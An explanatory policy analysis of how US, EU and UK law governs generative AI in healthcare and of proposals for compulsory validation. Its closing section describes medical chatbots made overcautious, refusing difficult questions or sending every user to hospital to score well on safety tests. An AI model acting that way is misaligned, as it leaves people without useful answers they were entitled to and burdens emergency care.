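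In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of this system. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it tells companies when to expect the FDA to act. Software has to meet all four criteria to escape device law:

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse images or signals | Uses one glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
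| Works from accepted medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses information that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Gives a doctor a ranked list of glaucoma treatments | Gives the recommendation to the patient |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice | Shows the guideline behind a list of treatments for kidney failure, and any missing data | Advises on an emergency that leaves no time for review |

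The requirement for accepted information is hard for language models to meet. The FDA means information from sources such as textbooks, clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and approved drug labels. A model that answers from its training cannot reliably show where a statement came from. A tool that retrieves and displays a dated guideline has a stronger case for the exemption, although it can still misreport what the guideline recommends.

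The FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, objected that the FDA had added conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation a device, but it does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

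The guidance illustrates the new boundary with pairs of examples. Software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it needs authorisation if it also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection. Without authorisation, it may predict a patient's risk of future heart disease, but not the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours. It may also choose between physiotherapy and referral to a surgeon for someone with chronic back pain, but not for someone who has just been in an accident.

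In another example, which suits language models particularly well, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary that includes a specific diagnosis, provided that a professional reviews and finalises it. Lotter, an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, says the FDA would previously have regulated such software, and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases".

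The leniency depends on there being no other clinically appropriate option, and the maker decides whether its software meets that condition. A language model that omits the alternatives will also produce a single recommendation. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so this is a likely way for such a product to fail.

The exemption also assumes that clinicians will form their own judgment. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, including the results of any clinical studies. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. But the trial in Pakistan showed that people with time are also prone to it. Displaying the basis for the advice may not help, because citations can make wrong advice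 more convincing.

### Generative products without clearance

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative. UpDoc has announced the first cleared language model for patients. These claims could both be true, since the FDA may have classified the app by its fixed dosing protocol.

The FDA has given a handful of other generative products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but does not allow them to be sold. Two of them interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets companies collect data on real patients without premarket authorisation for their products. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

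Authorisation would not guarantee strong evidence of accuracy. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that the FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of all cleared AI devices. Most public summaries for devices cleared as equivalent to older ones lack details of the study design, the number of cases or the patients' demographics. A hospital may therefore be unable to find out from the FDA's records how often a cleared product is wrong for patients like its own.

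### The end of a federal disclosure rule

Software that device law doesn't cover could still come under a rule for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software.

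Since January 2025, vendors have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with a certified records system. The list, often called a model card, includes the tool's purpose, funding, training data, known risks, and performance in validation. Vendors have also had to identify and reduce the risks. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) predicted that the rule would cover language models if the vendor of the records system supplied them and clinicians used them to support decisions. The rule would not have covered a chatbot that a doctor opened in a separate browser window.

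The rule did not set a minimum level of performance. A vendor could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly, leaving the hospital to decide whether to use it.

In October 2026, ONC adopted a rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the requirements for model cards and risk management. It also ends vendors' duty to keep both up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, its audit office GAO confirms that the changes take effect on 28 December 2026. In early December the old duties therefore still formally apply, but vendors have little reason to prepare new model cards.

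According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

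Most public comments on this part of the rule opposed it. Some argued that ONC had misunderstood who the cards were for. They said a hospital committee can use a description of training data to compare products before buying one, and later to check whether the product performs as the vendor promised, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for it. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* makes the same objection and adds that each hospital will now have to devise its own questions for every tool.

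The objection is good, but disclosure helps only if buyers act on it. Ontario's procurement agency approved AI scribes even though it had test results showing that they wrote inaccurate notes.

ONC's case is weakest where it relies on other regulators. The FDA does not review decision support that meets the four criteria, including many tools built into health records. The discrimination rule covers these tools but deals with unequal treatment, so a tool that invented allergies equally often for every group of patients would not break it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that healthcare providers need model cards to comply with discrimination law, according to HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026). If he is right, removing the cards makes it harder to comply with the rule ONC expects to replace them.

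Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the same 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small practice that buys standard software usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

### Review by the practitioner in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law prohibits the use. To do so, they must also review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

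The standard is therefore a record-keeping standard. It can help a doctor notice that a note lacks an assessment or a plan, but a complete note may still recommend a treatment that the current guideline rejects. The act does not specify how to carry out the review, so the statute alone does not settle whether a doctor can skim the draft for ten seconds or must listen to the recording of the consultation again.

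It is also unclear whether the act covers a doctor who uses AI only as a scribe. The duty to review "all records" is a condition for using AI "for diagnostic purposes", so a doctor whose software only writes up the visit could argue that the duty doesn't apply. If the doctor also asks a model for a diagnosis, the duty seems to cover the notes.

The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The cap rises to $250,000 if someone knowingly used a patient's health information for financial gain. These limits apply to each violation in a year, however long the violation lasts, but the act does not specify whether a year of unread notes counts as one violation or thousands. After three violations, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence.

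The Texas act leaves review to the person who signs the record and sets no penalty for the software's maker if the software invents a diagnosis. Its only rule about the content of decision tools requires them to include the patient's biological sex as recorded. The maker could still face a lawsuit or a contract claim.

Human review can change many decisions when reviewers have to reach their own conclusions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. So the reviewers approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The software may have applied the criteria too strictly in those cases rather than hallucinated. These reviewers presumably had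 to decide each case, whereas a doctor with a finished note can simply accept it.

The public learned of these figures because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. SB 1188 does not require practitioners to log their corrections, so it will not produce comparable figures on how often AI-made records are wrong.

### Telling the patient

SB 1188 also requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires healthcare providers to inform patients or their guardians about AI systems, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. The attorney general enforces that law too and can seek civil penalties (Holland & Knight, 2025).

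California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each communication must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt. The authorities that license doctors and health facilities handle violations.

A message needs no such statement if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This exemption probably covers most drafted replies, because in the practice the California Assembly describes, the software suggests an answer and a clinician reviews it before sending. The rule gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, but it does not test how carefully they read. If a doctor approves a faulty draft without editing it, as many did in the message experiment, a patient in California would not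 be told that AI wrote it.

The exemption is still defensible. A doctor who has corrected a draft and takes responsibility for it is arguably its author, and patients might ignore an AI label that appeared on every message. Patients also could not tell from a label whether the advice on a blood clot was right, though they might be more inclined to call the clinic and ask.

### Forbidden uses

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and help with notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

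A ban is easier to apply than an accuracy standard because nobody has to measure accuracy, but it also keeps out products that work. In the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, participants with depression reported an average reduction in symptoms of 51%, according to the California Assembly. One trial is not enough to show that such products are safe without supervision, but under the Illinois act no amount of trial evidence would make an unsupervised one legal. State and federal policy may also conflict, because a phone service like Limbic's can operate in the TEMPO pilot without federal authorisation and still be illegal in Illinois.

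California's prohibition is narrower. Since January 2026, AB 489 has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law does not address whether the advice is accurate, so a chatbot that openly presents itself as software can recommend a wrong dose without breaking it.

### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law covers more decision-support software than American law does. It has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. Its maker needs clinical evidence and a certificate from an independent testing organisation.

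The AI Act adds to these duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment. It must then meet the same accuracy and oversight requirements as exam-marking software. Makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Hospitals that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

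The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the date when its duties on accuracy and automation bias would start to apply to AI in medical devices. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would move the latest start date to August 2028. Makers already need clinical evidence under the Medical Device Regulation.

NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it. A summarising scribe probably counts as a medical device and needs at least class I registration with the MHRA, the UK device regulator. Makers of class I devices, the lowest class, generally declare compliance themselves.

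DCB0129, a mandatory safety standard, requires the manufacturer to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A second mandatory standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or practice to do the same for its own use of the product. An invented allergy would be an obvious hazard to list, along with the steps taken to prevent it. Clinicians must also review an AI scribe's notes before relying on them. The standards leave the acceptable rate of invented allergies to the people who write the safety case, so two hospitals could reach different conclusions about the same scribe.

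In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

### What existing law leaves out

Under FDA guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Yet commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview, according to MedTech Dive. This is because a device is defined by its intended use, and companies sell ChatGPT and its rivals as general assistants. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it described the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people ask about their symptoms anyway. None of the laws described here would have required anyone to check the answer that preceded the bromide poisoning, because no clinic or practitioner took part in the conversation.

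Companies also design products to stay outside the rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many handle administrative work or follow established guidelines. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness advice, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Hippocratic AI builds voice agents for tasks that do not require a licence. One agent gives patients with chronic illnesses educational material and lifestyle tips tailored to their condition, according to the California Assembly.

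American regulators mostly treat AI scribes as office software. The FDA's guidance lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can fall outside medical device law. The California Assembly calls drafted notes and messages "clinical-adjacent" because administrative tools can affect care. That description is better because a scribe that invents an aspirin allergy can change treatment as much as a wrong recommendation can. NHS England's guidance shows that a health system can treat the summarising function as a medical device without banning scribes.

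Few of these rules require anyone to compare an output with a named clinical standard:

| Rule | Main duty | Standard for the output |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Maker shows safety and effectiveness, or equivalence | Depends on the device |
| US health-records rule, until 28 December 2026 | Vendor discloses how it validated a tool | None |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner reviews AI-made records | The medical board's rules on records |
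| California AB 3030 | Clinic labels messages that no provider has reviewed | None |
| Illinois therapy act | Professional approves treatment plans | Professional judgment |
| EU AI Act | Maker ensures and declares accuracy | A level appropriate to the product's purpose |
| NHS England scribe guidance | Maker and hospital assess hazards, and clinician reviews notes | Set in each safety case |

Leaving the standard open has advantages, because guidelines change faster than statutes and a law that named one edition would soon require outdated care. Malpractice law also supplies a clinical standard, since a court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. But that law applies only after a patient is injured and brings a claim, and the patient may never learn that an AI tool was involved.

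The most specific clinical standards are in the FDA's guidance on decision support. It refers to the current version of a drug's approved label and to practice guidelines identified by date or version, which are the references needed to check an output. However, the guidance presents them as features of software that can avoid regulation as a device. A company that believes its product follows the current label can sell it to hospitals without showing the FDA any of its outputs.

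## Proposals to make validation compulsory, and the objections

Proposals to go beyond current law range from licensing AI, much as states license doctors, to checking every output before anyone uses it. They differ in who would judge the software and how much a company would have to prove before patients encounter it.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

Bakul Patel, a regulatory director at Google, and David Blumenthal, of Harvard's school of public health, propose overseeing clinical AI much as society oversees doctors. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, summarises their article in *JAMA Health Forum*. An AI tool would first take traditional certification exams. It would then work under expert clinicians, as new doctors do in residency, and be retrained and recertified over time. The certifier could be the FDA or a new public-private board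 with the power to withdraw a certificate. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have also proposed licensing clinical AI.

Patel and Blumenthal argue that nobody can evaluate every possible interaction before release. They propose a board to certify models, and call this an oversight mechanism rather than a regulatory scheme. The difference would be small, though, if hospitals and insurers refused to use uncertified tools. Patel's employer makes models that the board would certify, so it matters who sits on it.

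The exam is the weakest part of the plan. Leading models already score above 95% on Japan's national medical exam, yet even the best system in the NOHARM study gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Supervised practice would reveal more, because the model would have to handle real patients and incomplete records. But a residency lasts years, and companies often replace a model within months. A faulty update would also simultaneously reach every clinic that uses the model, so recertification should happen after each major update as well as at fixed intervals.

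The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business federation, rejects general "competency" as a standard. In its comments to the FDA, it asks for tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The benchmark results support this, since a model can explain a dose well but calculate it badly. A licence could address the objection by defining a scope of practice, such as adjusting blood pressure drugs for adults except pregnant women.

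### Accreditation and regulatory sandboxes

An accreditor could examine hospitals instead of models. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI and announced that a voluntary certification would follow. Inspectors can ask who approved a tool, whether the hospital tested it on its own patients, and how staff report errors. But a hospital with excellent procedures could still buy a bad AI scribe, and hundreds of hospitals might repeat the same tests.

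In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI strains existing device rules, even those that follow a product from design through to use, because its outputs vary, its functions are broad and its links to other systems are complex. They favour adaptive policies and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products in real settings under a regulator's supervision.

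A sandbox produces evidence from real care, as the FDA's TEMPO pilot should, but it needs an exit rule that states in advance how long the trial lasts and which results would end it. Otherwise a company could keep offering an unproven product indefinitely. Ong and colleagues also call for international harmonisation, which could spare companies from repeating the same tests in each country. Some local testing would still be needed because languages, available drugs and guidelines differ.

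### Shared monitoring after release

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the free-market think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes keeping the FDA's review before sale and adding monitoring after sale only for AI devices whose outputs vary unpredictably and could cause medium or serious harm.

Under one proposal, the maker of a device that changes as it takes in new data would periodically rerun the test set from the original FDA review. The intervals would lengthen while the results stayed stable. Reusing the cases and their answers keeps the tests cheap, but a fixed schedule can miss sudden changes. If tests were due after one, two, four and eight months, a change caused by a supplier's update just after the fourth month could go unnoticed until the eighth.

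For devices with built-in randomness, including those based on language models, hospitals' record systems would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of deterioration. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary figures in a registry without sharing patients' records. The registry would alert the FDA, the maker and the hospitals to bad trends. If one hospital had far more errors than the rest, the cause might be its patients or procedures rather than the software.

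Paragon defines unpredictability as different outputs from identical inputs, and excludes hallucinations that occur every time. A device that always recommended the same wrong dose could therefore fall outside the scheme. The registry would also count only the errors that people notice. If reviewers catch a third of errors, as doctors did in the experiment with drafted messages, a reported error rate of 1% means a true rate of 3%. A hospital whose reviewers became careless would report fewer errors and look safer. Hospital record systems also don't capture chatbot use at home.

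### A check on every output

The Texas rule on reviewing AI-made records and the compulsory attestation that Ontario's auditors recommended come closest to requiring a check of every output, and both rely on clinicians to do the checking. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output is "not realistic or sustainable long term".

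The measurements support her, since correcting a note in the MedStar simulation took several times as long as the roughly 45 seconds a scribe saves. Having clinicians check every answer from public chatbots would be unworkable. Spending one minute on each of 40 million answers a day would require about 83,000 clinicians working eight hours a day.

A law could instead require software to check every output and a person to read only the doubtful ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, this approach still left 10 of the 50 fabrications undetected. The law would have to name the reference that outputs are checked against and set a minimum catch rate, or a company could comply with a checker that approved everything. It would also need another way to deal with omissions, since software misses most of them.

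| Proposal | Sets the standard | Tests | Pays | Liable for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | FDA or a national board | Examiners and supervising clinicians | Public and private funders | A licence alone does not settle this |
| Accreditation | Accreditor | Hospital, subject to inspection | Hospital | Hospital, clinician or maker, under existing law |
| Sandbox | Regulator | Company and participating clinics | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |
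| Shared monitoring | FDA sets broad goals | Makers, hospitals and records vendors | Participants, by a formula not yet agreed | Maker or provider, under existing law |
| Check on every output | Legislature or regulator | Software, a clinician or both | Hospital or vendor | Often the clinician who signs |

### Who should answer for errors

Groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is true of the model's general error rate, which a single clinic cannot measure, but the maker cannot see whether a hospital gives its doctors 20 seconds or two minutes to read each note.

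Under the learned intermediary rule, American courts sometimes shield a device maker from some liability if it has disclosed the device's risks and benefits, because a health professional decided that the device suited the patient. Paragon Health Institute argues that this protection would not cover complex AI whose workings a professional cannot assess. Makers would then have a financial reason to join a monitoring scheme. But courts may not accept the argument, and a maker could point to the doctor's signature on the note as evidence that the doctor assessed the output.

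A sensible division of liability would hold each party responsible for the errors it can prevent. The maker would be liable for a drug that its AI scribe invents in normal use, the hospital for running an outdated version or leaving no time for review, and the doctor for ignoring a clear warning. If the doctor bears all the liability, the maker gains little financially from improving its software.

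### Responses to the FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, providers and device companies all took part. Several of these groups had already stated their positions in earlier FDA consultations.

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, according to MedTech Dive. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, has called for continuous risk assessment throughout a product's life. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wants stricter requirements and wants users to know how often a device is likely to hallucinate. Providing that figure would require a standard way to count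 hallucinations, because error rates depend heavily on how strictly someone counts.

Clinicians want safeguards but do not want to do the testing themselves. In the 2025 consultation, medical groups said that reporting problems was the manufacturers' job. The American Osteopathic Association (2025), responding to earlier draft guidance, wanted the FDA to make several voluntary items compulsory, including risk assessments and detailed device descriptions. It also wanted labels to state which patients and regions the training data came from. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight proportionate to risk.

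The American Hospital Association submitted recommendations on the new paper on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Its earlier *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* warned that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for hallucination and drift. The association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to align new requirements with existing ones, the trade magazine 24x7 reported.

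Device makers have mostly defended the existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that their lobby group, AdvaMed, thought the FDA already had sufficient powers both before and after a device is sold, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups also told the FDA in the later consultation that existing controls were enough for monitoring.

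Views vary more among individual companies. Elad Walach, head of the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc considered the FDA's leadership essential, because without it companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and a hasty reaction to them. UpDoc already has a clearance, so firm rules would also hold back competitors that lack one.

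The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include developers of general-purpose models, supports the FDA's idea of grading a product by its independence and the harm it could do, but only as a guide to evidence and risk controls, not as a new system of legal classes. It wants clear criteria with worked examples, but no abrupt category lines that manufacturers could design around. These demands are hard to reconcile because clear criteria tend to produce clear lines. One solution is to scale the number of tests with the risk. By the 3/n rule, halving the permitted rate of harmful answers doubles the number of tests a product must complete without a harmful answer.

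The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a later visit with one that tells them to change a medicine immediately. The contrast is fair, but people don't always wait for the visit before acting. The man with bromide poisoning, for example, seems to have acted on a general statement about chemistry.

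### More proof before sale, or more monitoring afterwards

The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. The concern about delay is a medical argument, because if a tool prevents injuries, patients will suffer some that it could have prevented while its maker gathers more proof.

Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad tool would be and how quickly monitoring would expose it. Suppose a trial lasting d months would reliably separate good tools from bad ones. A tool has probability p of being good, in which case it prevents B injuries a month. If it is bad, it causes H injuries a month until monitoring exposes it after m months, which is sooner than the trial would have ended. Immediate release then leads to fewer expected injuries if

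p × B × d > (1 − p) × H × m

Suppose a trial would take 12 months and the tool has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it would prevent 10 injuries a month. Waiting for the trial would lead to 96 additional injuries on average (0.8 × 10 × 12). If a bad version would cause 30 injuries a month for eight months before the harm was detected, immediate release would lead to 48 on average (0.2 × 30 × 8), so release is better. If it would cause 100 a month, the average rises to 160 and waiting is better. If faster monitoring exposed the harm in two months, the 160 would fall to 40 and release would be better again. This calculation gives equal weight to injuries that a tool causes and injuries it fails to prevent, which many doctors would dispute.

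Fast monitoring is difficult to guarantee. US law lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but the agency has described this authority as limited and its resources as inadequate for a large expansion, according to Paragon Health Institute. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that the agency could not monitor AI after sale on its own. If the FDA accepted less proof in return for monitoring that never took place, patients would have neither the fuller proof nor the monitoring to protect them.

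Developers' own figures are not a safe substitute for monitoring. Paragon cites a 2021 study in which a widely known sepsis prediction tool, made by the records company Epic, performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. The tool was not generative, but relying on a vendor's tests is just as risky for generative tools.

A staged release avoids much of the dilemma. At 200 reviews a month, clinicians need about eight months to detect that the rate of harmful answers has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. If the product handles a million conversations a month, patients receive about 80,000 harmful answers in that time. If the company first limits the product to 1,600 conversations and clinicians review them all, about 16 answers will be harmful, and clinicians can correct any they read before patients do. The review would take about 67 hours at two and a half minutes per conversation.

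This is close to the supervised practice that Patel and Blumenthal propose. It does not reveal very rare dangers, so a product that sets insulin doses would still need a larger study before general release. For a product that explains what insulin is, a short supervised stage followed by monitoring could be enough.

### Compared with the care patients get now

A regulator that compares a chatbot with an attentive specialist may reject a tool that would help people who have no doctor. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, made this argument in its comments on the FDA's paper. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the group wants the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would realistically receive, which in some rural and poor areas means waiting months or getting no care. Michelle Tarver, who directs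 the FDA's device centre, expressed a similar hope in 2024, when RAPS quoted her on the promise of AI devices for communities losing health facilities.

The argument is sound, but its result depends on who uses the tool. Suppose that serious errors affect 2% of patients who see a doctor, 3% of those who use the AI and 10% of those who get no care. If a share w of the users would otherwise get no care, the AI reduces errors when

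3% < 2% × (1 − w) + 10% × w

which means that w must exceed 12.5%. In a county where half the users have no alternative, the AI cuts serious errors from 6% to 3%. In a city where only 5% have none, it raises them from 2.4% to 3%.

A product approved for the county will probably spread to the city, because it costs less than a doctor's appointment. The FDA could ask makers to monitor who uses a product and what care it replaces. Without that information, present care is a lenient standard, and it may not be the care that the typical user would otherwise get.

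### Standards that differ and go out of date

Critics of compulsory validation can point out that doctors disagree and guidelines change, so a test that accepts only one answer would penalise reasonable care. A legal standard could avoid this by following the NOHARM study and failing an answer only when every member of a panel considers it dangerous. Disputed cases would not count towards the pass mark.

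Validation certificates go out of date, but regular maintenance can mostly solve this. Each certificate could list the guideline editions used in its test and require the answer key to be updated when a guideline changes. If a new edition affected 40 of 3,000 test cases, the examiners would need to rewrite only those 40, although the company would have to rerun the whole test if it altered the model. Somebody has to pay for this work every year, and certificates will become outdated if a proposal funds only the first one.

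A national test also cannot represent every clinic. Rariy wants validation to include community clinics, home care and virtual care as well as academic hospitals. A central examiner could test an AI system on facts that hold everywhere, such as which drugs are unsafe together, and leave each hospital to test it on local protocols and patients' accents.

### Costs for small companies and hospitals

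A validation study costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $2 million study would cost $2 per user for a company with a million users and $200 per user for one with 10,000. The Consumer Technology Association, most of whose members are small businesses and startups, has urged the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates and build oversight through public-private partnerships. It also acknowledges that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools after hospitals adopt them, or how.

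The FDA could link the proof it requires to the number of people exposed. This would be better than exempting small companies, because a wrong dose from a startup is as dangerous as one from Google. A startup could begin with a few hundred supervised patients and pay for a larger study only when it wanted to expand. Public test sets and shared laboratories would lower the cost for everyone, although the examiners would have to keep some cases secret.

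Small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI, according to 24x7's account of the hospital association's earlier comments. A rule that made every hospital validate its own tools could therefore keep AI out of the places where patients wait longest. Paragon Health Institute similarly objects that costly oversight schemes would increase the advantage of rich health systems. These objections favour central testing by the maker or an independent laboratory, with a short local check.

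Shared oversight also gives industry a chance to shape the rules. The Chamber wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know a great deal about how their products fail, but they also benefit from easy tests. A board could take their advice but let only people with no stake in the results choose the secret test cases and set the pass marks.

### Systems that are too cautious

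A maker that fears failing a safety test can make its product refuse difficult questions or tell every user to go to hospital. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to count both the harm of directing patients to care they do not need and the harm of failing to direct them to care they do need.

Suppose 10,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 100 of them have an emergency. A cautious version sends 99 of the emergencies to hospital, along with 990 other people. A less cautious version sends 95 of the emergencies and 198 others. The cautious version catches four more emergencies but causes 792 more unnecessary visits, or 198 for each additional emergency. That might be acceptable for chest pain in older people, but the same approach to every complaint could overwhelm a small emergency department.

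A chatbot that sent every user to hospital would get the best score on a test that counted only missed emergencies. A better test would set a limit for each kind of error, and would count a refusal as an error when the question had a safe and useful answer. A person who gets no answer may consult a worse source or keep taking the wrong dose.
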